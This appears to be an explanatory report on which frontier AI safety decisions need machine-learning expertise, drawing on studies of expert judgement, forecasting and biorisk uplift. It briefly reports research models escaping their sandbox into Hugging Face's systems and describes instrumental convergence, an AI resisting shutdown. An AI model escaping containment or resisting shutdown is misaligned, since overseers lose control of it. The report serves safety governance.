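# Which frontier AI safety decisions require machine learning expertise

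## The four decisions and the kinds of knowledge they draw on

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They are trained on very large amounts of data, and current ones can write software, answer scientific questions and work on a task for hours with little direction. The companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, repeatedly face the same four safety decisions.

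Threat assessment determines which serious harms a model could cause and how. A company can revise its assessment at any time, but it cannot undo what it has already done based on it. Deployment determines who may use the model, for what purposes and with which protections. A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw access quickly, but this does not undo earlier harm. Release of weights determines whether outsiders may download the numbers that make up the trained model. Release is permanent because nobody can recall the copies. Incident response determines what to stop, repair and disclose after something has gone wrong. A company can easily restart a system after a needless shutdown, but it cannot easily recover stolen data.

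Each of the four decisions breaks up into smaller questions, or component judgements, and many of these have little to do with machine learning (ML). ML expertise is a working knowledge of how to train, test and change models, enough to do this work or find errors in it. A deployment decision, for example, includes judging whether a test measured the model's full ability, which takes ML expertise. It also includes judging whether the law requires the developer to tell a regulator, which an excellent ML researcher may not know.

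### From training to release

Developers make a model in a series of training runs. In the largest run, a program adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts text well. Later runs train the model to follow instructions and carry out work. Many of these runs use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, a program scores the attempt, and the weights shift to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

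The next steps differ in detail between companies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its protections, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). During research, the model stays in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access, and automated systems monitor its output. OpenAI says it does this because nobody can yet rely on alignment alone (the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm.

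In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work outside the sandbox. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as a large change in risk. External deployment greatly increases the number and variety of users, some of whom will try to make the model do harm. Outside testers examine the most capable models before external deployment, and investigators look for abuse afterward.

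So in-house use is already a deployment, and it can go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model built for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use.

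### Evaluations, thresholds and safeguards

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for the most severe risks, describes two kinds. OpenAI can run automated evaluations on every model the rules cover because they need few resources. "Deep dives" need more, and include laboratory studies and red-teaming, in which experts attack the system to find its weaknesses. In both, testers want to know what a determined adversary could get out of the model, so they test a version that almost never refuses and give it the best supporting software they have. Drawing out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation. More elicitation could always reveal more ability, so OpenAI treats any single round as a lower bound on what the model can do.

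A risk threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the company must have stronger protections. It is based on a threat model, which describes how the ability could lead to a specific harm, including who would act and what they would need. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives "novice" actors, people with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable experts to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or can carry out the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. Protections must be in place before release at High and during development at Critical, where the 2025 rules also call for halting further development until the company has specified what protections would suffice.

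In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it has placed at that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. This came after research models escaped their isolation in July and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

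Safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful use or behaviour. Some guard against malicious users, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring requests, or admitting only vetted customers. Others guard against the model itself, such as limits on its permissions and a log of its actions that it cannot edit. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is the residual risk. A company can set out its reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and conceded that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

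### Three things people mean by "ML expert"

The best-known kind of ML expertise is building models, which involves choosing data, keeping a training run stable and changing a model's behaviour through further training. Testing models is a separate skill that involves designing evaluations, eliciting the model's capabilities and judging what a score means. A third kind is understanding why a model behaves as it does, which includes explaining a strange action and predicting whether it will recur in a new setting. Researchers in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, do some of this.

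One person may have all three, but none implies the others. OpenAI built the long-running model and had tests for it, yet its staff still encountered failures that the tests had missed. The distinction matters most where a safeguard depends on claims about untested situations. For example, OpenAI lists possible grounds for trusting a powerful model, and one is that it applies human values consistently "in novel settings". No finite set of test scores can establish that, so someone has to argue from the scores to the new settings, and the argument needs a theory of why the model acts as it does. Such a theory may not exist yet for many behaviours, and where it doesn't, hiring more people who can build models will not supply it.

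A single job can require several of these kinds of knowledge. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the duties included developing threat models, running capability evaluations and setting risk thresholds. Running the evaluations requires ML expertise, a threat model for a pathogen also requires biology, and setting a threshold involves judging how much danger is tolerable.

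### The other kinds of knowledge

Risk management is a discipline with its own standards and a long record in fields such as medical devices and nuclear power. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides it into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Planning includes setting the criteria for acceptable risk, and evaluation compares the analysed risk with them. Setting the criteria first guards against choosing them to fit the result. The paper also finds that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it. This is some evidence that knowing the models well is not enough to produce a sound process for managing their risks.

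Law helps determine what counts as a disaster. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. OpenAI applies both definitions, and no experiment on a model could show which is right, because the difference comes from statute and from the company's own choice of focus. Lawyers also work out which incidents the company must report, to whom and by when.

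Security specialists protect the weights from theft and the company's systems from intruders. Much of their work (encryption, access controls, staff screening) predates modern AI. OpenAI sought this expertise separately when it planned a Frontier Risk Council of "experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners", Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*.

Understanding what a threat involves requires domain science. Domain experts developed OpenAI's biological evaluations, which cover the making of a weapon from idea to release, including tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. The company's safety advisers may also ask outside specialists for an opinion, and the 2025 framework notes that these specialists "may not necessarily be AI experts". OpenAI accepts that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so for that threat it turns to governments.

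Executive accountability depends more on a person's position than on what they know. Someone must have the authority to accept a risk on the company's behalf and must answer for it afterwards. At OpenAI, an internal committee advises the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision, including whether to accept residual risk. The board can reverse that decision.

### How much does a non-specialist need to know?

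Few people have more than one or two of these kinds of knowledge, so the people who decide must depend on one another. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) gives a useful account of how this can work. Sociologists of science had already shown that people without scientific credentials sometimes know things that scientists do not, and that technical decisions should therefore draw on more than credentialed scientists. But they had not explained how to decide who else should be included. Collins and Evans proposed that people should join the technical part of a decision because of their specialist experience, whether or not they have credentials, and that everyone's rights as citizens should be treated as a separate, political matter.

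They distinguished levels of expertise. Contributory expertise is enough to contribute to the work of a field. Interactional expertise is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do that work, without being able to do it. Collins was the prototype of interactional expertise. After years among physicists searching for gravitational waves, he could discuss the subject well enough to pass for an expert, though he could neither run the experiments nor work through the mathematics.

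Collins and Evans's main example is a failure to combine two bodies of knowledge. After the Chernobyl disaster, radioactive fallout contaminated hill pastures in Cumbria, in north-west England, and government scientists advised on what to do with the sheep. The local farmers had long experience of how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills, next to a nuclear plant. They had what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise, in some respects more than the scientists, but the scientists were reluctant to listen. One side needed to learn enough to talk to the other, though the farmers would not have had to learn radiation science. The side that can talk to the other is responsible for combining the knowledge properly. In an AI company, the virologist need not learn to train models if the testers learn enough virology to use her knowledge, and the testers are then responsible for using it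 correctly.

Two further ideas in the paper matter for staffing. A manager has "referred expertise" if she once did contributory work in a related field and so knows from experience what a sound contribution takes, even if she could not make this one. But Collins and Evans held that scientists outside their specialism have nothing special to offer as scientists, so on this view a famous ML researcher's opinions about smallpox carry no more weight than any other citizen's. "Discrimination" is the ability to judge a claim by its surface social and logical features. A board member with no technical training can ask whether the source has been unreliable before, whether the claim contradicts itself, and whether it is suspiciously convenient for the person making it.

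She should also distrust her own confidence. Specialists close to a dispute see the counter-arguments and stay unsure, while people who learn the result from summaries become certain sooner. An executive who reads a two-page summary of a month of testing is in the second group.

### A test of necessity

A component judgement requires ML expertise if it could change the decision and people without that expertise could neither make it themselves nor spot a wrong one in a written report.

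Suppose a report concludes from a model's score on a set of virology questions that the model falls short of the High threshold. The testers used the ordinary public version, which refused a third of the questions, and they counted each refusal as a wrong answer. The score therefore understates the model's knowledge of virology, perhaps badly. The error could change the decision, since the threshold determines which safeguards the company must build. A lawyer or a virologist could miss it, because every question is sound and the arithmetic is correct. Catching the error requires ML expertise, but the evaluation also requires someone who knows virology, since only they can say whether the questions were the right ones.

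The test includes the written report because that is what most decision-makers see. This also makes the test demanding. An ML specialist is not necessary just because she would answer faster or a little better. Whether a specialist is necessary can also change over time. Once the standard form for such reports includes the share of questions refused, a careful lay reader can catch this particular mistake, but the form will not help with a kind of mistake nobody has seen before.

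Where expertise is necessary, an expert can produce evidence by running an evaluation and writing it up, check evidence that others produced, or vote on the decision. Producing evidence takes contributory expertise. Checking it usually does too, because someone who has never run an evaluation will not know which omissions matter. A voter needs only interactional expertise, enough to follow the checker's objections and notice when the answers to them are weak. So when a judgement passes the test, ML experts have a strong claim to produce and check the evidence, but a much weaker claim to a vote, because the vote also settles how much risk to accept.

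The weakness of this division is that others can ignore an expert who has no vote. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership may decide without the advisory committee's participation. Even for producing and checking, the claim is only as good as the expert's judgement. Research on expert accuracy shows that this judgement is reliable in some conditions and poor in others.

A hospital's decision about whether to buy a new CT scanner has the same structure. The manufacturer promises images as good as the old machine's at half the radiation dose. The purchase could depend on whether that holds for the small tumours this hospital looks for. A finance director reading the brochure would not notice that the comparison used only slim patients, for whom low doses work best, so the hospital needs a medical physicist or a radiologist to answer that question. The purchase could also depend on whether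 the scanner fits the room, but a builder can measure that. Understanding how the machine turns X-ray readings into pictures also takes a specialist, but once the hospital knows the image quality, this knowledge does not affect whether to buy.

The hospital's own physicist would measure dose and image quality on a trial machine. A physicist from another hospital, with no stake in the purchase, would review the measurements. The board would then vote, weighing the scanner against two more nurses in the emergency department, a choice on which neither physicist has special authority.

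## When an expert's judgement can be relied on

Psychologists have studied experts in two traditions whose findings long seemed to contradict each other. One group of researchers followed firefighters, nurses and naval officers at work and documented how good their quick judgements could be. The other compared experts with simple statistical formulas. A review of 136 such comparisons, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, found the formulas clearly better in 63, the experts better in 8, and no difference in the other 65. In 2009 Gary Klein, who had studied fire commanders, and Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors of intuition, published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a joint attempt to settle when professional intuition deserves trust. They had expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

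### Regularity and feedback

"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) treats skilled intuition as recognition. A fire commander senses that a building is about to collapse because the signs match a pattern he has met before. This can only work if the environment is regular, so that the signs reliably go with what happens next, and if the commander has had the chance to learn the pattern through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

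Nurses in neonatal intensive care can learn to recognise infection because it produces regular signs and test results soon show whether they read those signs correctly. Some could pick out infants with a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A stock trader also gets plenty of practice and quick results, but has no such regular signs to learn from, because any public sign that a share will rise should already have raised its price.

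Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting is the best-known case of experience without skill. Tetlock collected long-term forecasts of strategic and economic events from highly educated, experienced experts. Fifteen years later, their predictions of political events had proved no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. That goes somewhat beyond the result, which shows that experience did not help with those questions but does not rule out that some other method might.

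Feedback can also mislead an expert. An early twentieth-century physician was often right about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and he did not wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to her skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt sure of them. It is more useful to ask an expert how many times she has made this kind of judgement, and how soon she found out when she was wrong, than to ask how sure she is.

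### Which safety judgements qualify

Engineers can learn to debug training runs reliably because they get quick, repeated feedback. They watch the loss, a number that measures how badly the model is predicting its training text, and many faults change it in recognisable ways. An engineer who suspects a bad batch of data can restart from a saved copy without that batch and see within hours whether the problem has gone. She may do this hundreds of times over her career. Her skill is less certain for the very largest runs, because there are few of them to learn from, and for faults that never affect the loss.

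Elicitation gives lopsided feedback. A tester who thinks a model can do better than its score suggests can give it better tools and try again. If the score rises, she was right, but if it doesn't, she learns much less, because a more skilful tester might still have raised it. Testers therefore become good at finding hidden ability without learning when they have found all of it. People who design safeguards have a similar problem, since they have a record of the attackers a filter stops but not of those who slip past unnoticed.

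Estimating the chance of a catastrophe fails both conditions. Suppose one expert puts the chance that a release leads to disaster at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. Twenty comparable releases without a disaster would not show who was right, because the chance of such a run is 82% if the first expert is right and 98% if the second is. Real releases are also not comparable, since each model differs from the last.

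Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, but an expert can also reach an answer by reasoning. An engineer can calculate the load a new bridge will bear without having seen a bridge fail, because others have tested the theory she uses on thousands of structures. Frontier AI has little theory of that quality, so for now any estimate of the chance of catastrophe is mostly judgement, even when it is accompanied by extensive technical work.

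### Reputation as a substitute

When a company cannot check a judgement, it tends to rely on the standing of the person who made it. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether an expert's standing predicts their performance. They studied 123 specialists in medicine, epidemiology, ecology, and animal and plant health at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. Participants briefly described their training and experience, then privately scored everyone present, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on test questions in their field. They then answered five to ten factual questions, which the organisers had drawn from unpublished results, regulatory databases and similar sources.

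The participants agreed closely about who the best experts were. People's scores for themselves correlated with their colleagues' scores for them at 0.68 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. But a person's standing had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any workshop. After the participants had discussed the questions and answered again, the correlations ranged from −0.47 to 0.12, where a negative number means that more respected people were more accurate. Five of the six were negative, so more respected people may have been slightly more accurate, and groups of 13 to 25 people are too small to rule that out. Even at −0.47, reputation would account for less than a quarter of the variation in accuracy. Each workshop had at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate, and Burgman and colleagues concluded that only testing could identify them.

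Later studies reached similar conclusions. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* scored 76 people on questions about the Great Barrier Reef and found no clear link between performance and age, title or employer, although those who had published at least one paper or report gave better-calibrated answers. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* found no detectable relation between accuracy and education, publications or experience, but a moderate one between accuracy and knowledge of statistics.

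Specialists may even be worse at forecasting results in their own area. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* found that researchers were more optimistic about studies in their own specialism than about those outside it. Their error score was also slightly worse there, at 0.61 against 0.52, though chance could explain the difference. None of these studies tested AI researchers, but a company that asks the team behind a safeguard how well it will hold up should bear in mind that the team may be similarly optimistic.

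### How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Many safety decisions depend on how capable models will soon be, and AI experts' forecasts of this have been tested. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later scored the forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes were known by then. Four of these concerned AI performance in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome.

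| Result that AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Domain experts and superforecasters both expected slower AI progress than occurred, but the experts were less wrong. The experts may have done better because specialists expect more from technology than outsiders do, rather than because they knew the field better. The same optimism would explain why experts did worse on two questions about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual figure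 was $7.50. The experts were also less accurate on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual members did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Kahneman and Klein would expect this when the available signs are only weakly predictive, because people apply such signs less consistently than a formula does. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

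The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The tournament's designers had also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term warnings to trust. So far, an AI expert's accuracy in predicting next year's test scores is not a reason to give more weight to their estimates of catastrophic risk.

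More recent forecasts have also misjudged the speed of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, and the median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

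Todd's own forecasts were little better. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. He attributes his errors to assuming a rate of progress between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and to misjudging how test scores rise when the underlying progress is steady. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate. At least one forecaster has therefore learned from the feedback that short-term capability forecasting gives.

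Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the AI test FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest miss on any of the tests was on Cybench, which measures hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. So a company should probably take an ML expert's view of next year's capabilities over a political forecaster's, compare it with the trend line, and plan for the possibility that both are too low.

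### The developer trial

In early 2025 METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, ran an experiment to measure how much AI tools speed up programmers, a question close to ML experts' daily work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each one. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not make the work look more productive just by adding lines of code.

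The researchers also gave outside experts a detailed description of the experiment and asked them to predict the result. Economists expected AI to shorten the tasks by 39%. ML experts, some of them from frontier AI companies, expected 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Knowing how the models worked gave the ML experts almost no advantage over the economists, perhaps because the result depended on things that neither group studied, such as how well developers knew their own code.

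The developers' estimates were no better. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the work they believed it had saved 20%. They never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they could not learn from hours of practice how AI affected their speed.

The result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR has since tried to update it. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment, which gathered data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial now finished about 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits about 4% faster, but both margins of error included no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the experiment missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. Many developers now refused to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they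 might have to do them without it.

METR then turned to less rigorous methods. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (METR, 2026) used records of work with a coding agent to estimate that seven of METR's technical staff had completed tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without it, and treated this as a loose upper limit on the real benefit. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers (2026), the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have overcorrected for it.

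This matters for safety because companies want to know how much their models are speeding up AI research. Rapid acceleration could produce far more dangerous models before anyone has built protections for them. According to METR, Anthropic's published reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 included surveys of fewer than 20 people, and its report on Claude Mythos used a poll of 130. METR recommends asking managers or researchers who specialise in productivity rather than the engineers whose work is being assessed. An ML engineer can report what she used the model for, but judging by the trial, she is badly placed to measure how much more she achieved.

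### Weighting experts by their answers

A company can test its experts if reputation and confidence are poor guides to their judgement. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed the standard method and set it out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. The organiser asks each expert the questions that matter, mixed with test questions whose answers only the organiser knows. The expert's performance on the test questions determines how much her opinion counts on the others.

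An expert answers each question with three numbers: a low figure that she thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle figure that she thinks it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high figure that she thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Suppose a company asks three people what percentage of the tasks in each of five sets an unreleased model completed. Ana tests models for a living, Ben is a celebrated researcher, and Chloe is a cautious generalist.

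| Task set | True score | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 15, 25, 40 | 15, 20, 25 | 5, 40, 80 |
| 2 | 62 | 50, 65, 80 | 55, 60, 65 | 20, 50, 90 |
| 3 | 45 | 30, 40, 55 | 30, 35, 40 | 10, 50, 90 |
| 4 | 18 | 10, 20, 35 | 15, 20, 25 | 5, 40, 80 |
| 5 | 74 | 55, 70, 85 | 55, 60, 65 | 20, 60, 95 |

The method first measures calibration, which is how well an expert's stated chances match what happened. Each expert's three numbers divide the scale into four bands, and over many questions the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares *p* and the observed shares *s*. With *N* questions, the mismatch is

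2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

where the sum runs over the four bands and an empty band adds nothing. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by bad luck, which statisticians read approximately from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Ana's ranges contained the truth every time. It was below her middle figure twice and above it three times, so her mismatch is 1.25 and her score is 0.74. Chloe also scores 0.74. The truth exceeded Ben's high figure three times out of five, so his mismatch is 11.7 and his score is 0.009.

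Chloe's ranges, however, are so wide that they are not very informative. The method therefore also scores information, which measures how much more concentrated an expert's probabilities are than an even spread over the whole scale. The score for one question is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*w*), where *w* is the share of the scale that each band covers, and the expert's score is the average over all the questions. Ana scores 0.92, Ben 1.77 and Chloe 0.09. Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, which gives Ana 89% of the total weight, Chloe 9% and Ben 2%. Cooke's method also allows a minimum calibration score, which would probably exclude Ben.

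Now the company asks whether better elicitation would take the model past a danger threshold, which nobody knows. Ana puts the chance at 40%, Ben at 5% and Chloe at 50%. The simple average is 32%, while the weighted average is 40%. In an ordinary meeting, Ben's reputation might well have pulled the estimate below both averages.

Five questions are too few to rely on. One more correct range would have raised Ben's calibration score from 0.009 to 0.10, so a real exercise needs more questions, and good ones are hard to find for frontier AI. The organiser must know the answers but the experts must not, and the questions must resemble the one that matters. Burgman and colleagues suggest using unpublished data, past cases and data from other places. A company constantly evaluates its models, so it has plenty of unpublished data and could ask its testers for three numbers before every evaluation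 with almost no extra effort. But these results become outdated, since an expert who understood last year's models may misjudge a new kind. There are also no past cases to use for catastrophes. The company could test its experts on benchmark scores instead, but the tournament found no link between that kind of accuracy and any particular view of long-term risk.

### Why a poor forecaster may be a good diagnostician

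An ML researcher could fairly object that almost all of this evidence concerns prediction. Someone whose predictions about 2026 were wrong may still be excellent at finding out why an evaluation went wrong, since that doesn't require forecasting.

The objection is right, because professionals are normally skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". An earlier review by the psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations in which researchers had found real expertise, including astronomers, chess masters and livestock judges, and others in which experienced people performed poorly, including stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. Auditors, for example, may judge firm figures such as unpaid invoices well but do much worse at spotting signs of fraud. So the 2054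 forecast is no reason to doubt an ML expert who reports that testers counted refusals as wrong answers. She can show the refusals, and another tester can rerun the questions.

But the objection does not make every judgement about the present reliable. Developers in METR's study said that AI had saved them 20% of their time on work they had just finished, when it had slowed them down. An expert's diagnosis can be relied on when the expert has often been able to check similar ones, or when someone can check this one. If the diagnosis is that a model failed because a tool crashed, anyone can repair the tool and try again. But there is often no way to check a diagnosis that a model behaved well because it has good values.

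An expert who is skilled at one kind of task may be wrongly trusted with the other, and Kahneman and Klein warn that neither she nor observers can easily tell where her skill ends. In their experience, people in fields with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, such as structural engineers, are better at declining questions outside their competence. Frontier AI safety has few of these advantages, so whoever runs the meeting has to ask which kind of question the expert is answering.

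ML experts may also be unfamiliar with ideas that matter for safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academic researchers. It found that 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal. An agent told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then fetch the coffee. This idea underlies many threat models in which an AI resists human control. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the link was weak and may mean only that worried people read more about safety.

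The survey has clear limits. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Only 16% worked in industry, so the figure may not hold for frontier companies. The survey also measured familiarity with terms more than understanding of ideas. About 43% of the same experts were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, a basic concept in the theory of machine learning, and 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, whether or not they knew a term for this. The survey still shows that a person can have a successful career in machine learning without studying the arguments about how AI might escape control. A company that wants someone to assess that threat should ask candidates about those arguments.

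## Assessing threats

A company has to turn an argument about how AI might cause harm into a testable threat model before acting on it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of existing studies, argued that a sound threat model and a robust way to test it are both needed to say with confidence whether AI increases biological risk. The review found the research young, often speculative, or limited in its methods.

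At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. The *Preparedness Framework* sets five criteria for the dangers the company tracks most closely. Only one of them, that testers can measure the capability behind the harm, plainly calls for ML expertise. The other four concern the harm itself. It must be severe and have a plausible causal path, it must be out of reach with older tools, such as those of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

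### Who would do what

"Someone with a science degree and no laboratory experience makes a known pathogen within a year" is a much better description of a threat than "The model could help terrorists", which is too vague to test. From the more specific description, testers can work out whom to recruit, what to give them and how long to wait.

AI companies have mostly chosen to assess threats from similar actors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared the rules of six member companies in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). All six asked roughly whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon. But Anthropic assumed an attacker with a basic science background, funding and up to a year, while Microsoft set separate levels for people with a doctorate and people with less training. These choices affect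 the result because a model that explains textbook methods well may help a beginner greatly and a professional hardly at all.

Intelligence analysts, police and scholars of terrorism can say which actors exist and what they want. Much of the best evidence is secret, so a company can hardly check their answers and depends on governments. ML expertise adds little at this step unless the actor is the model itself.

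### What the actor can do today, and what stops them

Uplift is measured against a baseline, which someone has to choose. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, and Amazon and Meta used whatever else was publicly available at the time of the test. Suppose each year's model raises a beginner's chance of success by a fifth. Each new model adds only a little compared with the tools already available, but after four years the chance has about doubled. A fixed baseline reveals this cumulative increase, though the Frontier Model Forum notes that it may become too inflexible as the world changes. Choosing the baseline is a policy decision over which ML researchers have no special authority.

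The assessors then look for the bottleneck, the obstacle that stops the actor. Better instructions don't help someone who already has good ones but cannot get the materials. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing separately whether a model can help with ideas, with materials and equipment, with design and troubleshooting, and with release, and whether it can do biological research on its own. The Forum warns that information alone may not overcome practical obstacles such as lack of access to a laboratory.

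An ML researcher who has never worked in a laboratory needs a laboratory scientist to identify which of these steps people fail at, and a second laboratory scientist can check the answer. The best person to check it may be someone who has recently taught beginners, because experienced scientists can forget how hard the work once was.

### Measuring what the model adds in biology

The Virology Capabilities Test measures practical knowledge of laboratory methods, including how to work out why an experiment failed. Virology experts developed and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require the model to interpret an image. Beam's developers used only the other 107 and warned that the score does not represent performance on the whole test. A virologist who saw only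 the headline score would not know that the image questions had been left out.

An ML researcher could make the opposite mistake and misread what a score means in biology, for example by treating 31% on a similar test about dangerous pathogens as a failing grade. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reports that 31% is above the median score of expert biologists who answered questions chosen to suit their own specialisms.

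Leading models now outscore experts on several such tests, but those scores don't measure how much the models would help a beginner. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured this for work done on a computer and found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a long written virology task, on which people without models did about as well as people with them. The researchers suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. If so, the models helped most when lack of information was the main obstacle.

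In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, studied the question in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters turned off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked without guidance for eight weeks on tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

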